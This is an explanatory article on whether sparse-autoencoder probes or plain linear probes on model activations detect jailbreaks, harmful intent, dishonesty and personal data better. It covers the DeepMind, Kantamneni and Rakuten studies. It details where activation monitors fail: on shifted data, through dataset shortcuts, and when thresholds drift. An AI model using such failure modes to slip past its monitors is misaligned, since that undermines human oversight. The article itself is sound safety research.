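The SAE computes its reconstruction from the original activation and can't add information, so the drop in performance must come from something the SAE discards or distorts. This hardly matters on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the dense probe misranks about one harmful-harmless pair in 1,000, while the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction misranks about one in 20. This is probably because familiar prompts contain many overlapping cues, so a probe can lose a few and still work, whereas only some of those cues remain useful on a new jailbreak. SAEs are trained to reconstruct the bulk of the activation, and a component that contributes little to that reconstruction can still be important to a detector.

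### Four possible explanations

Overfitting to individual training prompts can't explain the difference, because both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on validation prompts they hadn't seen. The SAE probes must have relied more on patterns that hold for HarmBench and Alpaca but not elsewhere. Smith and colleagues give four possible reasons and guess that several apply.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. If so, a sparse probe could not capture it well even with a perfect SAE, while a dense probe could add up slight contributions from a great many concepts. This would be a problem for SAEs in general, since harmful intent is something people especially want to monitor. "Harmful" could also be a vague label that depends on the values of whoever applies it, though it would then be surprising that the dense probe generalised so well. A reader who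 commented on the post suggested that the model may have its own notion of harm, which overlaps heavily with the labellers' notion but is not identical to it. An SAE could then capture the model's notion perfectly and still do worse than the dense probe. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, as a fairer test.

In two of the explanations, the problem is the quality of the SAEs. The latents may represent the relevant concepts imprecisely, or some concepts may have no latent at all, which forces the probe to approximate them with others. Better training could fix either fault. The loss in the reconstruction and the improvement from fine-tuning on chat both fit this account. However, if latents were missing because the SAE had seen too few prompts like those used to train the probe, adding those prompts to the SAE's fine-tuning data should have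 helped. The team tried this and found no significant difference, though the measurements were noisy.

The remaining explanation is that an SAE also has latents for accidental patterns, and that these are just as clean as its latents for danger or violence. Limiting the number of latents would then not favour the right ones, because training chooses whichever best separate the training set. *When Benchmarks Lie* gives some evidence for this from classifiers trained on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The study retrained each classifier many times, leaving out a different dataset each time, and looked at the 50 latents with the largest weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, 28% of them lost at least half their weight or changed sign when a particular dataset was missing, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. Removing suspicious latents is apparently not enough to fix this, since switching off the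 14 unreliable ones on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.001 because other latents made up for them.

### The question-mark latent

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the datasets. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. It turned out that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A probe could therefore score well by treating questions as harmless. The researchers also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and standardised the two datasets before the final comparison.

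The researchers doubt they would have noticed the question marks using dense probes alone, unless they had read the prompts themselves. They also concede that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults without an SAE. Because the fault lies in the data rather than in the model, a company preparing training data for a large private model could inspect it using a small open model that already has SAEs.

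The cleaning also makes the main comparison harder to interpret. A dense probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned that questions are harmless and done worse on the new prompts. The 0.999 score of the dense probe trained on the cleaned data is therefore partly due to the SAEs, and someone who trained a dense probe without a similar check of the data might get a much lower score.

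### Why the team cut back on SAE research

In the same post, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. It said the probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own", but other results had also been discouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAE probes rarely beat simpler ones, Apollo Research had found the same for deception, and other groups had been disappointed when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. SAEs also had known faults, including absorption and missing features. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, useful tasks where they beat other methods should be easier to find.

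The team still expected SAEs to help researchers explore a puzzling behaviour or dataset when they don't yet know what to look for. But it thought the field had over-invested in SAEs, and that further work should focus on understanding their faults instead of improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment wasn't really a test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise any better than a dense one. He would prefer a test in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use, since that draws on human understanding. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that harmful intent is a task people care about. A slightly lower score would not have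 bothered him, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks seems right that the experiment can't show whether the SAEs failed or whether the idea that fewer concepts generalise better is wrong. Either way, someone choosing a detector has a reason to use the dense probe.

The team has largely stood by its decision. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, concludes that the prediction that sparse SAE probes would generalise better "by and large seems to have been false". It recommends using SAEs to discover unexpected things, and a purpose-built dataset once researchers know what they want to study. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

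The team kept making SAEs, however. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a new free collection covering every layer of five Gemma 3 models. For the chat models, the team fine-tuned general-purpose SAEs on the models' own replies, as the March post had recommended.

### Harder tests of dense probes

The dense probe's AUROC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement, so the SAE probes could at best have matched it. They did worse on this task with this model, but the result could have been different on a harder task. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, neither kind of probe was close to perfect on datasets it had not been trained on, and which did better depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 on prompts from the training datasets to 0.912 on unseen datasets, where the SAE probe's was 0.838. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe did better,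 classifying 76% of the prompts correctly against 68% for the dense probe.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, got far worse results from dense probes. They trained the probes on the last token's activations in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the training datasets, but they caught at most 31% of harmful requests from HarmBench, which these probes had not been trained on, and one probe caught none.

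Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of them. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions so that they no longer resembled the original requests, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of those tested as harmless. Simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests in these datasets tend to be phrased, which is a shortcut much like the one found through the question-mark latent. DeepMind's team had removed the question-mark shortcut and trained on look-alikes, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

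The two studies also measured success differently, which probably matters. Wang and colleagues counted correct decisions at a fixed threshold, while DeepMind's team reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above 0, and in training harmful prompts score around 3 and harmless ones around −3. If all scores are 4 lower on a new dataset, harmful prompts score around −1 and harmless ones around −7. The AUROC is still 1.0, but the probe flags none of the harmful prompts.

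### Reusing a probe on a newer model

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) measured both the ranking and the threshold. Tsatsos mainly wanted to know whether a company has to train a new probe each time it replaces its model. He trained dense probes on four base models, which have been through general text training but have not yet been turned into chatbots. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from the same base: the developer's chat version and a distilled model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on text written by its stronger reasoning model, R1.

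Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. One prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and another asks how to kill a person. He always tested a probe on types of prompt he had left out of its training.

The probes worked about as well on the successor models as on the base models. Their AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the distilled models.

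A rotation of this size weakens a probe only modestly. If nothing else changed and the two groups of prompts formed round clouds of equal spread, the probe would keep a share of their separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87% for 30 degrees. An AUROC of 0.90 would then fall to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's direction, where it has no effect on the score.

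The probes did much worse on a second set of prompts. Tsatsos combined 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmful-sounding but benign prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark with 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29 to 42% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts, and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the share of harmful-sounding benign prompts flagged rose to between 38 and 68%, although the AUROC had barely changed.

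The base-model probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 when ranking toxic prompts above benign ones that sound harmful. A classifier using only the text scored 0.64, so the weakest probe gained very little from the model's activations. On XSTest, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20.

These scores are far below DeepMind's 0.999, even though DeepMind's test also included prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. Tsatsos had about a ninth as many training prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and used base models instead of a chat model. Some of the false alarms may also be labeling errors, because OR-Bench labels prompts as benign using its own moderation process.

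Tsatsos set each threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the probes then caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The default threshold is lower and catches more toxic prompts, but it also produces many false alarms on benign ones.

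## Sparse features against plain probes on 113 tasks

Google DeepMind's comparison covered only one task, on which the dense probe was nearly perfect. Kantamneni and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, on 113 tasks, and focused on conditions where dense probes might struggle. Their study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

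The researchers expected SAE probes to do worse than dense probes when good training data is plentiful, because an SAE discards information. But a dense probe trained on few or badly labelled examples can easily learn the wrong direction. In those conditions, the benefit of starting from a short list of meaningful latents might outweigh the loss of information.

### The tasks and the probes

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Harder questions include whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence logically follows from another. The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the researchers repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All probes used the last token's activations at one layer. For Gemma, this was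 layer 20, where the dense probes did best.

The SAEs for Gemma had 16,000 to 1 million latents, of which each probe could use only 16 or 128. To choose them, the researchers calculated for each latent i

dᵢ = | average of fᵢ over positive examples − average of fᵢ over negative examples |

where fᵢ is how strongly the latent fires. They kept the latents with the largest dᵢ and trained a linear probe on those.

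This rule favours latents that fire strongly in general. Suppose one latent averages 10 on positive examples and 8 on negative ones, while another fires at exactly 1 on every positive example and never on a negative one. The rule ranks the first higher because its averages differ by 2 rather than 1, although the second separates the classes perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out this weakness and add that, in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, correcting for scale helped only probes with fewer than 32 latents, so the weakness may have held back the 16-latent probes but probably not the 128-latent ones.

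The competition came from five standard methods applied to the raw activations:

- logistic regression, which is the linear probe described earlier
- logistic regression on only the directions along which the activations vary most (PCA regression)
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

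Logistic regression won most often, so the extra flexibility of the other methods rarely paid off.

### The quiver of arrows

A practitioner who already has five methods needs to know whether adding SAE probes would improve their results, not whether SAE probes are better on average. Kantamneni and colleagues call their test of this the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they trained all five baselines, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data (examples held back from training), and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then added the SAE probes to the set and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUROC measures how much the SAE probes help a practitioner who has to choose a method without seeing the test data.

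Picking the winner on the test data instead would flatter the SAEs. Imagine four tasks on which a baseline and an SAE probe are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80, but chance moves each measured score up or down by 0.02:

| Task | Baseline | SAE probe | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
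| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

When the probe is chosen by its test score, adding the SAE probe seems to raise the average by 0.01, even though it contributes nothing. With six equally useless SAE probes instead of one, the average would rise to almost 0.82. If the probe is chosen on validation data, the luck that gets it chosen is unrelated to its luck on the test data, so the average stays at 0.80 in the long run.

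In 2024, after a two-week research sprint, the two lead authors published *SAE Probing: What Is It Good For? Absolutely Something!* It reported that SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time across different amounts of training data, and on more than 60% of datasets when many labels were wrong. They later added a notice that their results had become "substantially more negative". *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that they had been excited about wins on very noisy datasets, but that these wins became unreliable once they chose methods by validation score rather than by the best test score.

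### Results in good and bad conditions

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the baselines slightly lowered the average test score. The chosen method stayed the same on the other 99 tasks, so the drop must come from those 14, where the SAE probes did a little worse on average than the baselines they replaced.

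The researchers then made the conditions harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they varied | How they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95% of examples positive | Quiver |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test examples | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

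The researchers dropped the quiver for the last two conditions because it depends on validation data that resembles the test data, and wrong labels or a shift would make the two differ. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions, and with shifted data they often did worse. The results were similar on Llama, where the researchers repeated every condition except shifted data.

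The quiver test is less informative for very small training sets, where SAE probes had seemed most promising. With so few examples, most methods score perfectly on validation, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The test is therefore close to a direct comparison of an SAE probe with a baseline at these sizes, and the SAE probe still didn't come out ahead.

Someone watching for rare misbehaviour has more lopsided data, with perhaps three known cases and thousands of harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested several kinds of probes on such data, for spam and for dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. For spam, doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language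 model added another 0.026, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse. With very few known cases, an operator may therefore gain more from training on all the negatives than from changing the probe's inputs.

### Why the latents failed on shifted data

The eight shifted tasks included harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests, translated texts, and questions about historical figures in which the researchers altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. In the 2024 version of this experiment, most differences were within the margin of error, and SAE probes did clearly worse only on the translated texts.

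One latent detected "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. The SAE had learned something narrower than the concept of a living room, probably because its training text was mostly English. OpenAI's SAE probes for harassment and violence also had trouble with foreign languages.

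The researchers also checked whether accidental patterns were the cause. For three of the shifted tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest difference between classes, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each one, and asked OpenAI's o1 to rank the descriptions by relevance. They then removed latents from the bottom of the ranking. This is a small, automated version of the test that Sam Marks later asked for, in which a person decides which latents a classifier may use.

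Pruning the list from eight latents to the top-ranked one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for an entailment task. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the paper's main text reports an increase of 0.077 but then concludes that all eight latents are needed. The appendix and the graph's caption both list this as the task on which pruning failed, so the 0.077 is almost certainly a decrease.

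Even where pruning worked, it recovered only a small part of the performance the probes had lost on shifted data. The latents' descriptions were also not a reliable guide to which latents to prune. For "living room", o1 ranked a latent about laboratory equipment last, but that latent scored 0.648 on the French sentences, slightly higher than the living-room latent.

### Pooling and dataset faults, tested again

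Kantamneni and colleagues then asked why Anthropic's bioweapons study had found better results for SAEs than they had. Anthropic had used max pooling, while their own probes used only the last token. When they switched the SAE probes to max pooling, the probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

Part of this gain could have come simply from reading more tokens, so they gave the baseline the same advantage. Their attention probe learns two directions, q and v. If xₜ is the raw activation vector at token t, the probe's score for the text is

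score = Σₜ wₜ (v·xₜ), where wₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The direction v scores each token, while q determines how much each token counts, with weights that add up to 1. Such a probe can separate the two prompts in the earlier example, which max pooling on raw activations could not. The harmful prompt had the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the harmless one had (3, 3) and (0, 0). If q and v are both (1, −1), the harmful prompt's tokens score 3 and −3, and the first gets nearly all the weight, for a total of about 2.99. The harmless prompt's tokens both score 0, so its total is 0.

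Once validation could also choose attention probes, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. On a hate-speech dataset, for example, the last-token baseline had an AUROC of 0.722, the best SAE probe 0.788 and the attention probe 0.812. The win rates are based on few cases. The researchers report a sample of 60 datasets, but their results table lists 46, and the three win rates correspond to exactly 1, 9 and 4 of those. The drop from nine wins to four supports their explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for Anthropic's result, since they had no access to Anthropic's data.

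They also retested the claim that SAEs expose faults in datasets. One task was to tell text by ChatGPT from text by people, and a single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 while firing mostly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers later found the same clue without an SAE, by running their ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The tokens it scored highest were also mostly punctuation.

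Another latent fired on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences where it differed from the labels were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000, although the researchers had noticed in 2024 that such votes depend on how the question is worded. Logistic regression revealed similar mistakes in the labels.

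The latent had one advantage over logistic regression. It was considerably more accurate when the researchers trained both on the original labels and tested them only on sentences where the vote had overruled those labels. A single latent has little freedom to fit wrong labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones.

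A dense probe is also limited as a way to find faults, because it has only one direction to inspect, and that direction mostly reveals the strongest pattern the probe has learned. The two lead authors think it would miss an accidental pattern that ranks second or third in importance, whereas an SAE probe's latents can be inspected separately. They also found the work considerably easier with SAEs because public tools already exist for browsing the latents.

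### Whether a better SAE would win

A reader of *Takeaways* objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than the baselines. The researchers used one layer for all tasks, and the model may represent some of the concepts clearly only at another layer, or nowhere. Other concepts, perhaps including harmful intent, may combine too many features for a sparse probe, while a dense probe can still add up weak clues. One person who replied agreed that using a single layer favours the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. The researchers also used test scores to choose which SAEs and how many latents to use, which slightly biased the results in favour of the SAEs.

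*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids most of these objections by using artificial activations built from known features. Each task is to detect one of these features, so an ideal SAE would have a latent for it. The paper scores classifiers by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Logistic regression averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Current SAEs therefore do worse than logistic regression even when the target is a single feature of the kind they are meant to find.

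Newer SAE designs show little sign of closing the gap with plain probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on a benchmark of probing with few latents, scoring 0.69 against 0.72.

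### A study that favours SAE features

Some studies still favour SAEs, including Rakuten's work on detecting personal data and *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025). In the latter, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models on tasks such as recognising jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic messages in several languages. They summed each latent's activity over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained logistic regression on all the latents. This beat both a probe on the last token's raw activations and a classifier based on word counts, with F1 scores above 0.8.

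The raw-activation baseline read one token, while the SAE features covered the whole text. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the SAE from the benefit of reading every token. Attention probes revealed the same problem in the other study, but Gallifant and colleagues didn't test one.

The SAE features' lead was also small in places. For multilingual toxicity, one chart shows the SAE features at 0.85 to 0.90 and the raw activations at 0.80 to 0.85. But in the appendix table for the same task, the two never differ by more than 0.014. The SAE features are ahead in seven of the twelve comparisons, behind in four and level in one. At the middle layer of the 9B base model, for example, the scores are 0.794 and 0.792.

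The weak baseline probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't easily explain all of it. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared their pooled SAE probes with a last-token baseline, the SAE probes still lost or tied on about four datasets in five. Converting latents to 0 or 1 made their probes worse, but they did this after taking each latent's maximum and kept only 128 latents, so their method differed from that of Gallifant and colleagues. If a latent fires at 0.3 on each of five tokens, Gallifant and colleagues count it as on because its sum is 1.5, whereas its maximum of 0.3 would count as off.

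Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They note that both groups examined pooling, so pooling alone can't account for the different results. Settling the matter would require a comparison that uses the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier. Until someone runs that comparison and includes an attention probe as a baseline, Gallifant and colleagues' results are better evidence for reading the whole text than for using an SAE to do it.

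## Rakuten's detector for personal data

Rakuten, a large Japanese internet company, uses SAE probes to detect personal data in the messages people send to its AI agent. It adopted them after they beat probes on raw activations, the opposite of the result in Google DeepMind's jailbreak test and the comparison on 113 tasks. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the project as the first known use of SAEs by a company to guard a language model. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, co-wrote the 2025 study with Rakuten and so had a commercial interest in the result.

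Rakuten wanted to find any names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in its customers' messages, which are in English and Japanese. *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a Goodfire page for prospective customers, says the purpose is to keep this data from the outside companies that supply the models. The detector had to be cheap enough to run on every message. It also needed very high recall, because missing an address is worse than removing a harmless word. Goodfire had no access to real messages and trained the detector on ones written by a language model, because training on real messages would have exposed the data that Rakuten wanted to protect.

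### A second model beside the main one

The detector reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B rather than those of the main model, which answers the user. Llama is a smaller open model that processes the same message, and its own reply isn't needed. Rakuten can therefore use the detector with a main model whose activations it can't access, and keep the detector when the main model changes.

The drawback is the computing time for a second model. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) points out that some monitors can avoid a separate pass by reusing the main model's activations. Goodfire describes the side model as running in parallel with the main one, but if the aim is to keep personal data from an outside provider, the check has to finish before the message is sent, so the user has to wait for it.

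A side model also gives no information about what the main model is doing. This doesn't matter for detecting phone numbers, which any model can read in the text, but it means this design couldn't detect the main model deceiving someone.

### One message through the pipeline

The pipeline first cuts each message into chunks of at most 128 tokens, which overlap by 32. Activations tend to grow larger as a text gets longer, and short chunks keep them in the range the probe met in training. Llama then processes the chunk, and the pipeline takes the residual stream after layer 12, a vector h of 4,096 numbers for each token. The rest is two steps:

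z = TopK(W·h)

label = forest(z)

W is the SAE's encoder, which turns the 4,096 numbers into 32,768 latents. Goodfire trained the SAE on general web text in English and Japanese. The SAE keeps only the strongest latent values and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. The detector doesn't use the SAE's decoder because it doesn't need to rebuild the activation.

The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of the training data and then vote. It gives every token one of five labels: name, address, phone, email or none.

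Llama might split the message "Aya Mori here, my number is 555-0142" into eleven tokens, two for the name, four for the phone number and five for the rest. At "Mori", a latent for surnames might fire at 0.9 and one for Japanese people at 0.6, with nearly all the others at zero. One tree might check whether the surname latent is above 0.4 and a latent for company names is below 0.2, and vote "name". If 90 of 100 trees vote "name", "Mori" gets that label. The four tokens of the phone number come after "my number is", and the forest labels them all "phone". "Aya" is harder to label because Llama reads from left to right, and its vector at that token contains nothing about the words that follow. Perhaps only 45 trees vote "name" and 55 vote "none".

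Goodfire scores whole items, such as a full address, in two ways. For an exact match, the labelled tokens must start and end where the item does. For a partial match, at least half of the item's tokens must be labelled as personal data, even if the type is wrong. In the example, the phone number is an exact match and the name is only a partial match. A filter that deletes the labelled tokens would still pass on "Aya", so a partial match can still leak personal data. An item can also miss an exact match for a harmless reason, such as a label that includes the comma after the item. Neither score measures how many items the filter removes completely, which is presumably what Rakuten would care about most.

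### Results on synthetic and real messages

Goodfire tested its detectors on synthetic messages like those in the training set, on a mix that included synthetic messages made to resemble Rakuten's traffic, and on real messages. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained the four kinds of personal data in different proportions.

The SAE probes had higher recall than all the other probes, and their recall fell much less from synthetic to real messages than that of the probes on raw activations. Attention probes came in between, even after Goodfire tried many settings and several variants. Those probes were designed to find the few tokens that matter in a whole text, which may be of little help when every token needs its own label.

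Goodfire also compared its best SAE probe with models prompted to find the personal data. The probe had an F1 score of 96%, against 51% for a prompted Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire takes this to suggest that a model's activations can hold a lot of information that prompting doesn't bring out. But only the probe had learned from labelled examples, so some of the difference must come from training. Goodfire adds that fine-tuning can work for this task. A prompted model also has to write its findings in a format that software can read. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that a small prompted model, Qwen2.5-3B, failed to do so on 2.5% of messy messages.

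An F1 of 96% doesn't show whether the detector met Rakuten's main requirement. A detector would have an F1 of about 96% if it found 99% of the items of personal data and 93% of its flags were correct, or if it found 93% of the items and 99% of its flags were correct. In the first case it would miss 10,000 items out of a million, and in the second 70,000.

Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much (15 times, according to the customer page) and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. A cascade would narrow the gap. The probe is cheaper because it uses a small model, not because it uses an SAE, and Goodfire says that its raw-activation probes offer the same saving. The SAE encoder has about 134 million weights, so it adds less than 2% to the cost of running all of Llama.

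### The case for a fine-tuned classifier

Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, on synthetic data for the same task. It did as well as the SAE probes on exact matches and better on partial ones.

This may be partly because DeBERTa uses the words on both sides of a token. In the example, it could use "here, my number is" to recognise "Aya" as a name. OpenAI (2026) built this ability into Privacy Filter, a free model for finding personal data, by converting a model that read from left to right into one that reads in both directions. Privacy Filter also chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for a passage instead of labelling each token separately, which makes it less likely to split a name.

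Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is better in some settings, but argues that probes are easier to extend. If Rakuten later wanted to detect passport numbers, it would have to train DeBERTa further and check that the model hadn't become worse at finding phone numbers, or else run another model. With a side model in place, Rakuten could train one more small probe on activations it already has, and the existing probes would work as before.

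OpenAI's description of Privacy Filter partly supports this. Users can't change what counts as personal data while the model runs, so a new policy requires further fine-tuning. OpenAI also warns that performance may drop on non-English text and non-Latin scripts, which would matter to Rakuten. Detectors can do badly outside the categories they were built for. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.17 for the best published system on a benchmark that combines ten datasets, because each system covers only a small part of the categories. A DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the combined data reached 0.65.

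That result also shows that one fine-tuned model can learn many categories together, as long as its owner knows them in advance. Privacy Filter covers eight, and it uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters per token. Rakuten's SAE encoder has more than 100 million parameters, not counting Llama's. In terms of compute, the side model makes sense only for a company that needs many detectors or changes them often.

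Flexibility also isn't a reason to prefer SAE probes, since a dense probe is just as easy to add. Unlike a dense probe, an SAE probe uses readable latents, which people can check for spurious correlations. Goodfire says it found the latents very interpretable in early investigations, but it left those results out of the study.

### Why the SAE probes won here

Goodfire was surprised that its SAE probes beat the dense ones at all, and it suggests four possible reasons.

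One possible explanation is that the change from synthetic to real messages is larger than the changes in earlier studies. Such a change can hurt a detector of personal data. Zafar and Nowaczyk tested three common kinds of detector on 560 messages with typos, missing punctuation, mixed languages and similar faults. F1 scores were 0.057 to 0.073 lower than on clean text, and the share of place names that Qwen2.5-3B found fell from 94% to 47%. Those messages came from templates, so real ones may be harder still. But a larger change doesn't explain why SAE probes should cope with it better, since they fell behind on unfamiliar prompts in Google DeepMind's test.

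Goodfire also points to the size of its SAE, which has 8 latents for each number in the activation, while earlier work mostly used 32. A larger SAE may split a general concept into many narrow latents, and a probe trained on little data may then pick latents that don't carry over to new text. Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse results on spam from an SAE with 262,000 latents than from one with 16,000, although the larger one also had fewer latents active at a time. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that size made little difference, and their smallest SAE for Gemma 2 9B had fewer than 5 latents per number. Goodfire's own SAE for Japanese had 32, and its probe still beat the dense probe on Japanese text.

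The token-by-token labels may be more important. Being part of a phone number is a simple property of a token, and an SAE could easily have a latent for it, whereas harmful intent may be spread over many concepts and a whole prompt. Reading individual tokens does help with personal data. *Speculative Probing* (2026) tested methods for recognising long documents into which the researchers had inserted a passage with personal data. A probe on a single vector summarising the document was right 72% of the time, while two methods that could pick out individual positions were right every time. However, neither used an SAE, and Goodfire's dense probes also read every token, so the token-by-token labels can explain the SAE's advantage only if its latents match the categories unusually well.

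Language is the explanation with the most direct support. On test messages similar to the training data, the SAE probes did better than dense probes in Japanese and in the two languages combined, but worse in English alone. The Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Goodfire writes that earlier studies covered only English, but Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language in three of their shifted tasks and found no benefit from SAEs. Their SAEs had probably been trained mostly on English text, whereas Goodfire's had been trained on plenty of Japanese, which may explain the different results. If so, the benefit comes from unlabelled Japanese text, which the SAE could learn from but the dense probe could not.

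The choice of classifier could also have favoured the SAE. Goodfire used a random forest on the latents and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, on the raw activations. Suppose that a token belongs to a name whenever the first number in its activation is larger than the second. Logistic regression captures this with the weights 1 and −1. A tree checks one number at a time, so it needs many tests to approximate the rule, but only one if a latent has already computed the difference. Goodfire tried logistic regression too and found that the tree-based methods worked best. But if it compared them on synthetic messages, logistic regression on the raw activations might still have done better on the real ones.

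### Wrong labels and synthetic examples

In another experiment, Goodfire gave between 1% and 50% of the training data wrong labels. The SAE probes generally did better than the dense ones, this time in English as well. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such benefit, but the two experiments were very different. Goodfire only swapped one kind of personal data for another, so a name might be labeled as a phone number but never as "none". Even if half the names were mislabeled and the errors were spread evenly, "name" would still be their most common label at 50%, with about 17% for each of the other three. In a yes-or-no task, by contrast, flipping half the labels at random destroys all the information in them.

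The swaps are also a mild kind of error for a filter, because it would still remove a name that it misclassified as a phone number. Training data in which the labellers had overlooked some names would be a harder and more realistic test. Nearly all the probes in this experiment, including the dense ones, used random forests, which may be why the dense probes lost their advantage in English.

Goodfire says that it also varied the amount of training data, but the appendix it refers to for details has no results on this. Tyagi and Heimersheim's work on spam offers some indirect evidence. Large amounts of machine-written spam made their probes worse on average. The SAE probes, however, kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many examples, while linear probes levelled off and a simpler method based on the average of each class got worse. SAE probes may therefore be less prone to learning the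 style of the model that wrote the examples. But when the researchers tested their probes on text messages instead of emails, this much synthetic data didn't reliably help.

### Later comparisons on other tasks

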